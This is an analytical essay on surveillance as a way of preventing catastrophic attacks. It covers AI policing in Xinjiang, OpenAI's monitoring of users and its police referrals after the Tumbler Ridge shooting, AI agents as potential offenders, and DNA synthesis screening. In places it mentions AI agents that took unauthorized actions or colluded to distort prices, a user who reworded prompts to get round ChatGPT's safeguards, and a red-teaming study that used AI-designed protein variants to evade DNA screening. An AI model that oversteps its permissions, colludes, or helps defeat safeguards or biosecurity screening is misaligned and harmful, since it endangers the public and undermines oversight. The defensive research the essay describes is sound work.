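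Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so prefectures that bought more might have differed in some other way that calmed protest. Beraja and colleagues tested some of the obvious possibilities. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that well-run or technically advanced places have fewer protests anyway. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. The estimate is still imprecise, and in the first version of the calculation it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. News reports may also miss protests. The economists reply that censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that the pattern is similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

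They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Reducing the effect of favourable weather by a quarter is useful to a government but far from total control. Their data also provide little evidence about Xinjiang, because the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts there.

The evidence on Xinjiang itself comes from testimony and leaked documents. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to family or neighbours. The Irish Times reports that another leaked bulletin credited measures such as removing "harmful software" with curbing communication both within the region and with the outside world.

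### A lone attacker with technical skill

China's success in suppressing protest is little evidence that it could contain Type-1 vulnerabilities. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd and frighten others into staying at home, and a protest fails if enough of them do. But fear does not deter the apocalyptic residual. The evidence suggests that China can suppress a good deal of dissent but is probably nowhere near Bostrom's policing standard.

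The platform might have caught a chemist who was preparing a weapon at home in Xinjiang in 2017. His electricity use could have brought an official to the door, and the menu included an entry for tools with no domestic purpose. But he would have needed only one believable explanation, and the same menu listed "renovation". If he was careful, he could easily have satisfied the other rules by carrying his own phone, driving his own car and leaving by the front door.

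Mass internment is a poor substitute for detecting attackers. If skilled attackers were no more likely than anyone else to end up in a camp, detaining one person in 13 would miss about 92 per cent of them, whereas the tolerable miss rate for the worst pathogens was about one in 100,000. The platform would have to be far better at recognizing skilled attackers than at recognizing ordinary terrorists, and nothing in its rules suggests that it would be.

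A current language model could connect separate clues better than the 2017 rules did. It could also take over work that exhausted the officials, one of whom lamented that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform's demands. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could sustain so many investigations by hand. If AI removes that limit, authorities could sustain investigations for any purpose, and the officials in Xinjiang were mostly not looking for people who might make weapons.

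Coverage is another weakness, as it is unclear whether the platform exchanges data with police systems elsewhere in China. When the platform lost track of someone's ID card, one explanation an official could enter was that the person had left Xinjiang, which a connected national system should already have recorded.

### Whether autocracies also become more exposed

Beraja and colleagues argue that AI and autocracy can reinforce each other, because police purchases of AI reduce unrest and the contracts help the firms improve. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers. The Xinjiang app helped the leadership control its own officials as well as the public, because it logged officials' locations and let their superiors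 track their work.

The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues instead that power is moving away from states. Law works by holding persons to standards and punishing them for breaches, but an autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be meaningfully punished. Some agents can already run on decentralised networks and move money without a human operator. Such systems also become harder to remove as governments build them into policing and administration. Veitch concludes that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies, because they cannot stop such agents at their borders either.

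The legal half of this argument is weaker for a state like China. The police in Xinjiang investigated people who stayed abroad too long without needing a legal category for them, and they wouldn't need one to seize a server. Dependence on AI is the more serious worry. In the Chinese data, police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits were desk officers. A force that has let its patrols shrink is less able to cope if the software fails or somebody subverts it.

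Still, Veitch offers a theory but no case of an autocracy losing control of an AI system, whereas the evidence that AI helps autocrats against protesters is statistical and fairly careful. That evidence covers facial recognition up to 2020, which does not act on its own, so it doesn't rule out his prediction. Both could be right, because a government might become safer from its citizens but less safe from its own software, against which surveillance cameras would be little help.

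### Exports, and similar systems in democracies

The technology has spread widely, and companies outside China sell it too. Steven Feldstein's bibliography for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has 1,300 entries on governments' purchases of AI surveillance in 75 countries. Beraja and colleagues cite Huawei's "safe city" system in Laos, a German company's sale to China and an Israeli company's sale to Brazil. They identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found that a first contract from a police force in a restive prefecture tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. The American company Thermo Fisher, meanwhile, supplied Xinjiang's police with DNA sequencers.

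Buying cameras is not enough to reproduce the system in Xinjiang, which also required hundreds of thousands of officials and a government willing to intern people without trial. Camera sales also do not bring the world closer to global governance, because each buyer watches its own population for its own reasons and has no contractual duty to look for people who threaten other countries.

Sania and colleagues expected the features that make a system useful for repression to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. In the United States, the private company Flock Safety runs number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record why they search its data, but the reasons they give are often too vague to audit. In Gaza, as in Xinjiang, human review stopped very little. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each military target recommended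 by the Lavender system, checking only that the person was male.

Moscow's Sfera system is a small real-world example of turnkey totalitarianism. The city introduced facial recognition in its metro as a convenient way to pay fares, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Some former protesters said officers arrested them ahead of public holidays, before any demonstration had begun.

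The comparison covers only six systems and examines features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work. So it can't show that such systems are equally dangerous everywhere, and one of its cases suggests they aren't. Amsterdam tested an algorithm called SlimmeCheck for detecting welfare fraud, and the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The city disclosed the pilot's results and shut the system down after a series of bias audits. Chinese authorities have disclosed no pilot results for the platform in Xinjiang and are still expanding it.

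## AI companies that monitor their users and alert police

Companies that run chatbots already operate a small version of Bostrom's Panopticon. Software flags a user, an employee reviews the flag, and in a few cases the company calls the police. This monitoring is far narrower than that of the Chinese systems because it covers only what people type or upload. The companies also can't arrest anyone. But people tell chatbots things they wouldn't say in front of a street camera, sometimes including plans to kill. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, contacted law enforcement about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

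### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for monitoring users. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse requests for instructions that could help someone commit violence. Separate automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort content into categories such as possible threats, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and look at the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban.

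Most of OpenAI's enforcement actions, including most bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. Only some cases go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Bans are also a common response to organized misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, banned later, that posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia. A ban removes such a group's accounts but leaves its members free to go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also warns that attackers may use different AI models at different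 stages of their work, in which case each developer sees only part of the plot.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

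In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" (The Independent, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, 2026). It did not call the police because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees debated the question, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

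The parties dispute how close OpenAI came to alerting the police. Teachers and students who sued the company in September claim that its software flagged "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended a referral, and that leaders vetoed it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs hold responsible, was involved in the original decision. British Columbia, which has also sued, alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral. The shooter's messages might settle much of this, but the public can't read them. The province's attorney general, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), says OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after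 the shooting and has refused to share them with the province.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says that OpenAI staff attended a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack without mentioning the account, and asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

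Nobody can know whether a referral would have stopped her. The police would have had eight months to act, but they already knew of her through earlier mental health contacts. A warning from OpenAI might have made them take that history more seriously, or it might have led to one more visit and no grounds to do more.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if the company discovered it today. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

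She said the work with experts on the criteria began "several months ago", so it started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by February, reviewing old bans again could have brought Van Rootselaar's account to police attention before the shooting.

Solomon asked for a review of this kind in March, when he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to reassess every message the company had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). Engadget could not establish whether Altman agreed (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, 2026). Altman pledged a report on the new procedures, and Solomon said Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts would help review high-risk cases. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety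 institute had access to OpenAI's protocols (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

Altman apologized to the town later that month. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies. The federal justice minister had threatened legislation in February, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. By April, ministers had secured promises and a chance to inspect the rules, but OpenAI still wrote those rules.

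### Where to set the threshold

A simple calculation shows what the choice of threshold depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will attack, *H* the harm that a referral would be expected to prevent if so, and *C* the harm that it does to a harmless user. Referral does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a needless police visit is a thousandth as bad as the harm prevented, OpenAI should report anyone with more than about a one in a thousand chance of attacking. At that threshold, the police would investigate up to a thousand harmless people for each attacker. The much stricter standard of "credible and imminent planning" makes sense if needless visits do serious damage, or if *H* is small because the police can rarely do anything useful with an early warning.

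In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his messages to the FBI, which alerted Brazil. *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a BBC report carried by MDZ, describes nearly two months of messages in which police say he planned to kill his eight-year-old son. Investigators say he also looked up poisons, including ricin, and reworded questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his property. A needless referral, however, can do much more damage than an awkward visit from police.

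The man spent 54 days in custody before a delay in the investigation led to his release without charge, with an electronic tag. His lawyer says that he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and had committed no crime. Rijo reports that the lawyer also complained that OpenAI handed over only the man's side of the conversation, which makes it harder to judge how far ChatGPT's replies had encouraged him. The investigation continues, and it is still unclear whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in custody for his fantasies.

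A lower threshold would also change what people are willing to type. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop confiding in ChatGPT, and so never see its advice to seek help. Attackers might also stop revealing themselves. To use invented numbers, suppose a high threshold catches half of the attackers who now reveal themselves, and a lower one would catch 80 per cent. If the lower threshold drove half of them to silence or to other software, it would catch only 40 per cent of the original group, fewer than the high threshold. Referral counts can't be used to measure how large the real effect is.

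Better detection makes the choice less painful. In OpenAI's early tests, a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding about as many abusive ones (Kumari, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*). Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. Violence is a harder problem because a reviewer can confirm an abusive image by looking at it, but a violent message is only weak evidence of what its author will do.

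### What the referral numbers show

This difference probably explains part of the contrast in OpenAI's figures. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is over 300 times the rate of its police referrals for violence in the following quarter. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the same six months, up from the 10 listed in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the previous six. Police rarely seem to start urgent inquiries about ChatGPT users.

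At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make 800 violence referrals a year. O'Leary says it has hundreds of millions of users. If it has 500 million, that is 1.6 referrals per million users a year. In the earlier Panopticon calculation, about 10 innocent people per million remained under suspicion after an officer's first check. By that comparison, OpenAI's threshold remains strict after the changes.

Whether it is too strict depends on outcomes that OpenAI has not published. Rijo points out that the company disclosed neither the number of arrests nor a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but supports this with links to two news stories, one about the contested Brazilian case. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be how many referred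 users turned out to be dangerous, and how many people committed attacks after OpenAI had flagged them and decided against a referral.

A British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 offers some evidence that monitoring misses some dangerous users. The inquiry heard of more than 30 cases, involving eleven models, in which AI had assisted people planning mass-casualty attacks, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator that gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its details may be unreliable. It also reports a finding by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, against 80 per cent for other models. If so, refusal, the safeguard that comes before any monitoring, is weak as well.

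### How much of the policing gap this closes

Company monitoring adds to a society's capacity for preventive policing, so it mainly helps with Type-1 vulnerabilities. It doesn't restrain governments, which can train or buy their own models. It has unusual geographical reach, since a company in California can notice a threat in rural Brazil that the local police have missed. But the company depends on those police to respond, and some governments would treat a dissident as a terrorist.

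Monitoring by AI companies falls far short as a general way to detect attackers, because any attacker who can manage without AI can avoid revealing their plans to it. If even one in ten of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers did so, the miss rate would be thousands of times too high for the worst pathogens.

Monitoring is more valuable when an attacker needs a very capable model to make the weapon, because he has to use a company's servers, steal the model or wait until someone publishes an equally good one. Refusals also matter more in this case, because a model that withholds a crucial step can stop a plot even if nobody identifies the plotter. Some attacks would still require physical materials, which allows other checks, such as screening DNA orders.

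Open-weight models limit this advantage. Their developers publish the parameters, so a user with suitable hardware can run them without any company seeing the conversation, and can retrain them to refuse less. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, monitoring can delay a patient attacker by about that long. The gap for a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, could be longer or shorter.

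A four-month delay could still prevent many deaths. If defenders need six months to prepare for a new method of attack, and start as soon as a closed model makes the attack possible, the delay cuts the period of exposure from six months to two. Developers can fix some software flaws within weeks, so they could finish before the delay ends. But if the defence took three years, the delay would remove only a ninth of the exposure, and if no defence were possible, it would only postpone the attacks. Monitoring during those months could also reveal how users were trying to use the new capability, and give governments a reason to restrict the release of similar open-weight models.

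Many attackers are not patient. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her, although other chatbots were available. Monitoring may work quite well against people like her, who are far more common than the careful, technically skilled attackers in Bostrom's worst cases.

The more categories companies report, the greater the potential for abuse. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's privacy policy outside the United States and the EU already allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company. A legal duty to report might have brought Van Rootselaar to police attention,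 but a later government could also require companies to report protest or insults, using the classifiers and reviewers already in place.

### Policing AI agents

So far the suspects have all been human. Campedelli (2025) argues in *A Criminology of Machines* that criminologists should also study AI agents (programs that plan and act with some independence) as participants in society and potential offenders. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had taken unauthorized actions.

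Campedelli distinguishes three kinds of misconduct by AI agents. Deviant behaviour departs from what designers or users expect, for example when two agents collude to distort prices without clearly breaking a law. Unlawful behaviour breaches a rule such as a privacy regulation. Criminal behaviour, such as fraud or breaking into a computer system, falls under criminal law. He wants criminologists to study all three, partly because deviance may reveal a weakness before it leads to a crime. Preventive policing follows the same reasoning, but it is easier to justify here than in Xinjiang because stopping a misbehaving program does not involve detaining people in camps.

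Developers would have to change their procedures considerably. A classifier that searches a user's messages for violent intent may find nothing if the harm arises from agents interacting with each other, which Campedelli thinks can happen without human direction. A review that takes a day is too slow for a program that can finish its work in minutes. A police referral helps only if there is a responsible person to visit, and Veitch argues that the law cannot meaningfully punish an agent.

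A developer has more control over an agent running on servers it controls than any police force has over a person. The developer can log every action, require permission for risky ones and shut the agent down. It has none of these powers over an agent that someone else builds from an open-weight model and runs on private hardware. One person could run thousands of such agents, so Bostrom's count of 8,000 people would no longer limit the number of attempts.

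## Controlling one dangerous supply: DNA synthesis screening

An AI agent on private hardware, where no company can monitor it, might design a virus, but somebody would still have to turn the design into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a specialist company. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a few closely monitored providers should make synthetic DNA as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Governments could then monitor DNA synthesis without having to monitor most people.

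*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls DNA the best point at which to stop an engineered pandemic. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA security, so they have a stake in that judgement. But they compared DNA with more than 200 alternatives, including pipettes and safety cabinets, and their choice makes sense because an order for DNA, unlike one for pipettes, reveals what the customer wants to make. DNA has also become cheap. Synthesizing the poliovirus genome cost researchers $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

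### How a provider screens an order

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A customer sends the provider a sequence of these letters, and a provider that screens takes four steps:

1. *Comparison.* Software compares each stretch of the order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. *Flag or clearance.* Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags the order if its best match is a sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it.
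3. *Customer check.* Staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use. They may look at the customer's publications and employer, and at sanctions lists.
4. *Decision.* The provider makes the DNA or refuses, and may report the customer to the police.

False alarms are common in the first two steps. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the leading comparison program, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. Such a rate would be disastrous in the Panopticon, but in DNA screening a false alarm usually means a delayed parcel and some questions from the provider, and it can affect only people who order DNA.

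The customer check helps distinguish a vaccine researcher from a murderer who wants the same virus, something cameras could not do. A person's employer and publication record are at least some evidence of what they intend. In a study cited by IFP, the check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check could add up to a fifth to the price of a first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

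### Rewriting a dangerous protein

AI has also made the comparison step less reliable. Much of the DNA that customers order contains instructions for proteins, which are folded chains of amino acids. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. Protein-design software can therefore change a toxin's amino acid sequence while keeping its shape similar, and a screening program that looks for similar sequences may miss it.

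Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how serious this was. They used open-source AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants got through. The researchers then worked with the suppliers to update the systems, which afterwards caught 97 per cent of the variants judged most dangerous. About 3 per cent still escaped, as Donlon reports. Because the variants were computer predictions, it is unclear how many would work in reality.

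A miss rate of 3 per cent is more than 2,000 times the 1.3 in 100,000 tolerable for the worst pathogens. If all of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers placed such an order, 240 would get it past the updated software. These figures overstate the danger, because few attackers could do the design work, a rewritten protein may no longer function, and a toxin doesn't spread from person to person. But the 97 per cent detection rate applies only to what 2025's design tools could produce.

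Customers can also order DNA in pieces, and short pieces give the software less sequence to check. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins, nearly all of them AI-designed variants, into about 700,000 fragments between 25 and 200 nucleotides long. They submitted each protein's fragments as a single order and counted the protein as caught if the software flagged any of them. Two of the four updated systems remained reliable down to about 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

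The paper also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that it is hard to use current design tools to change a protein enough to evade updated software without ruining it. These results are fairly reassuring about the tools in wide use. However, the fragments came only from designs that at least three of the four systems had already caught at full length, so the experiment provides little evidence about the designs that escaped. Several of the paper's authors also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. The paper warns that the present method will fail if AI learns to design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones, and that nobody yet knows whether software could recognize the danger in a short fragment of such a protein.

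### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaced voluntary guidance and self-certification for part of the American market. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarizes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework had started at 200 nucleotides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with disguised orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the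 whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. Someone who wants to end civilization is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy's value against the apocalyptic residual depends on whether suppliers that must screen some customers choose to screen them all. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy, Wang (2026) quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who hopes they will. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

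Congress could close the gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A similar bill is before the House. Unusually, the industry wants to be regulated. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a DNA company that loses orders to rivals who skip the checks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) largely discounts the concern that large firms welcome such rules because they burden small competitors, since the market is fragmented and screening software is cheap.

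Other governments had announced plans, but IFP wrote in June 2026 that mandates had "yet to be implemented". Britain had made mandatory screening a priority in its biological security strategy, and the EU had included screening in its otherwise largely deregulatory Biotech Act. British estimates put the benefit of a mandate at £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly from pandemics avoided, so the figure depends on how likely one thinks such pandemics are. China has a third of the world's providers of gene-length DNA, and the progress IFP describes there came from leading companies rather than a legal mandate.

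American rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. IFP knows of at least one German provider that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This commercial pressure is a modest substitute for global governance, and it affects only companies that want American business.

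### Suppliers who don't screen

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. A quarter of them are American, though the United States has 55 per cent of the world market, according to AEI. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the number of companies matters more than their sales.

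Companies that do screen don't always do it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus to a fictitious organization. IFP says that experts hotly debated the test's method, but that the industry's screening also proved inadequate in several unpublished tests.

IFP argues that screening can work without reaching every supplier. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. IFP also commissioned a model that tracks, step by step, whether something deters an attacker, whether he finds a supplier that doesn't screen, whether screening catches him, and whether he tries again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent of suppliers barely reduced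 the risk, because the attacker could easily go elsewhere. The risk fell quickly once coverage passed 50 or 60 per cent, and IFP set a target of 80 per cent by 2030.

The thieves wanted to stay out of prison, whereas people in the apocalyptic residual by definition accept their own ruin. Uncertainty might still deter some of them, because a person who is willing to die for an attack doesn't want it to fail. But if coverage is 80 per cent and screening suppliers recognize nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random is caught 72 per cent of the time and gets the DNA the other 28 per cent. That might be good protection against a handful of amateurs, but if 8,000 competent people tried, more than 2,000 would succeed.

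Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory, could remove the supplier from the process. Nearly all synthetic DNA still came from centralized providers when Carter examined the machines in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*. IFP says that few laboratories have them now, but that the machines will probably spread and make longer sequences. Under the new American policy, a new machine bought with federal research money must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in Wang's report that machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. As far as Sentinel Bio can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

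Sentinel Bio has also become less confident in screening itself. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who have spent years promoting screening, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own because there are new ways of joining short pieces of DNA. They add that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless providers update them. They remain optimistic about fixes, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working.

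Unlike the other kinds of surveillance, screening would be of little use to a tyrant. Eight years of order records might reveal a company's unpublished research, but they would hardly help a ruler find dissidents.

### Making attacks fail

A different approach is to accept that some attackers will get through and limit the damage they can do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called the approach "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not concentrate power in a central authority. Against a pandemic, these would include early detection of outbreaks, air disinfection with filters or ultraviolet light, protective equipment and faster vaccines, none of which requires knowing who the attacker is.

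The arithmetic of contagion favours this approach because partial measures multiply. Take a virus that each infected person passes to three others. Suppose that clean air prevents 40 per cent of infections, masks prevent 40 per cent of the remainder, and early isolation of the sick prevents 20 per cent of what is left after that. Each person then infects

3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.86

others, so the outbreak shrinks, although none of the three measures would have stopped it alone. Early warning helps in a similar way. If cases double every four days, an alarm 20 days sooner means 32 times fewer infected people when the response begins. But the same three measures would fail against a virus as contagious as measles. If each person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would still infect more than four.

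Bostrom says that a vulnerability "opens" when someone discovers the means of destruction, and can "close" when protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. Clean air and quick vaccines might therefore close the vulnerability to engineered viruses without ending the semi-anarchic default condition. This is the great attraction of defensive technology for people who fear the Panopticon.

IFP agrees that defences are the long-term answer, but expects them to take years to develop and deploy, even with AI. Covid-19 vaccines had the fastest rollout in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP therefore values screening mainly because it buys time. Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

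It is also hard to speed up defence without speeding up attack. The kind of software that Wittmann and colleagues used to disguise toxins can design proteins that bind to influenza or the Covid-19 virus, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* presents such proteins as possible new treatments. Private buyers may spend too little on protection, since much of the benefit of clean air in an office goes to people who never enter it. A government can pay for air filters or require them in building codes, but defence then depends on a capable state, though a much less intrusive one than the Panopticon would require.

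### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom accepts that controls on materials and equipment are an excellent way to reduce some threats, but not that they are a general solution, because they fail when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when everyone has them before anybody discovers the danger. In his story of the easy nuclear bomb, the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, and no government could have screened all the orders for them.

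DNA doesn't yet fit that description, but it is getting closer as benchtop machines spread and short pieces become easier to join. Attackers may not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that DNA can be altered in many ways without making it from scratch, and IFP considers controlling live pathogens comparably important, because modifying an existing microbe is far easier than building one.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's uses in biosecurity as to its threats. If AI made defence fast enough, wide access to the ingredients might not matter. Some evidence of faster work comes from an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds and more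 than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the cost of producing a test protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

However, scientists can already design a vaccine within days of an outbreak. If testing, manufacture and delivery then take a year, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would save only those few days. AI could also shorten the later stages, for instance by finding cheaper production methods, but it can do much less about regulators in 190 countries or people who refuse the vaccine. Defences that work against many pathogens and are already in place, such as air filters, avoid most of this delay, so they answer Bostrom better than faster vaccines do. But people would have to install them in billions of rooms before an attack.

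It is uncertain how long the defenders have. In one trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with help from the language models of mid-2025. The models gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP's authors, who helped fund the trial, would bet that it is the last of its kind to find so little effect. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a single trial with older ones is weak evidence of safety now.

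Faster defence also does not answer the other half of Bostrom's objection, that each targeted measure covers only some scenarios. Air filters do nothing against a nuclear explosion, for which he thinks there may be no protective technology. Even where protection is possible, it has to arrive in time every time. If ten dangerous inventions appeared over a century, and defenders had a 90 per cent chance of being ready for each, independently of the others, their chance of being ready for all ten would be 35 per cent. AI could improve the defenders' chances against each invention, but by speeding up research in general it could also increase the number of dangerous inventions.

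## Changing would-be attackers' minds: experiments with AI persuasion

Diverse motives are one of the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition, so a society could in principle leave that condition by persuading the apocalyptic residual to want something else. Language models have made this less far-fetched, because in experiments they now change opinions more than expert human debaters do. But even very successful persuasion would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities if Bostrom is right that halving the residual would plausibly cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

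### Why halving the attackers barely helps

Because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a future weapon would need, Bostrom suggests spreading the probability about evenly over orders of magnitude. For example, he thinks a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about equally likely to let that person kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the weapon needs more than 4,000 and at most 8,000 of them, which is a small part of the range.

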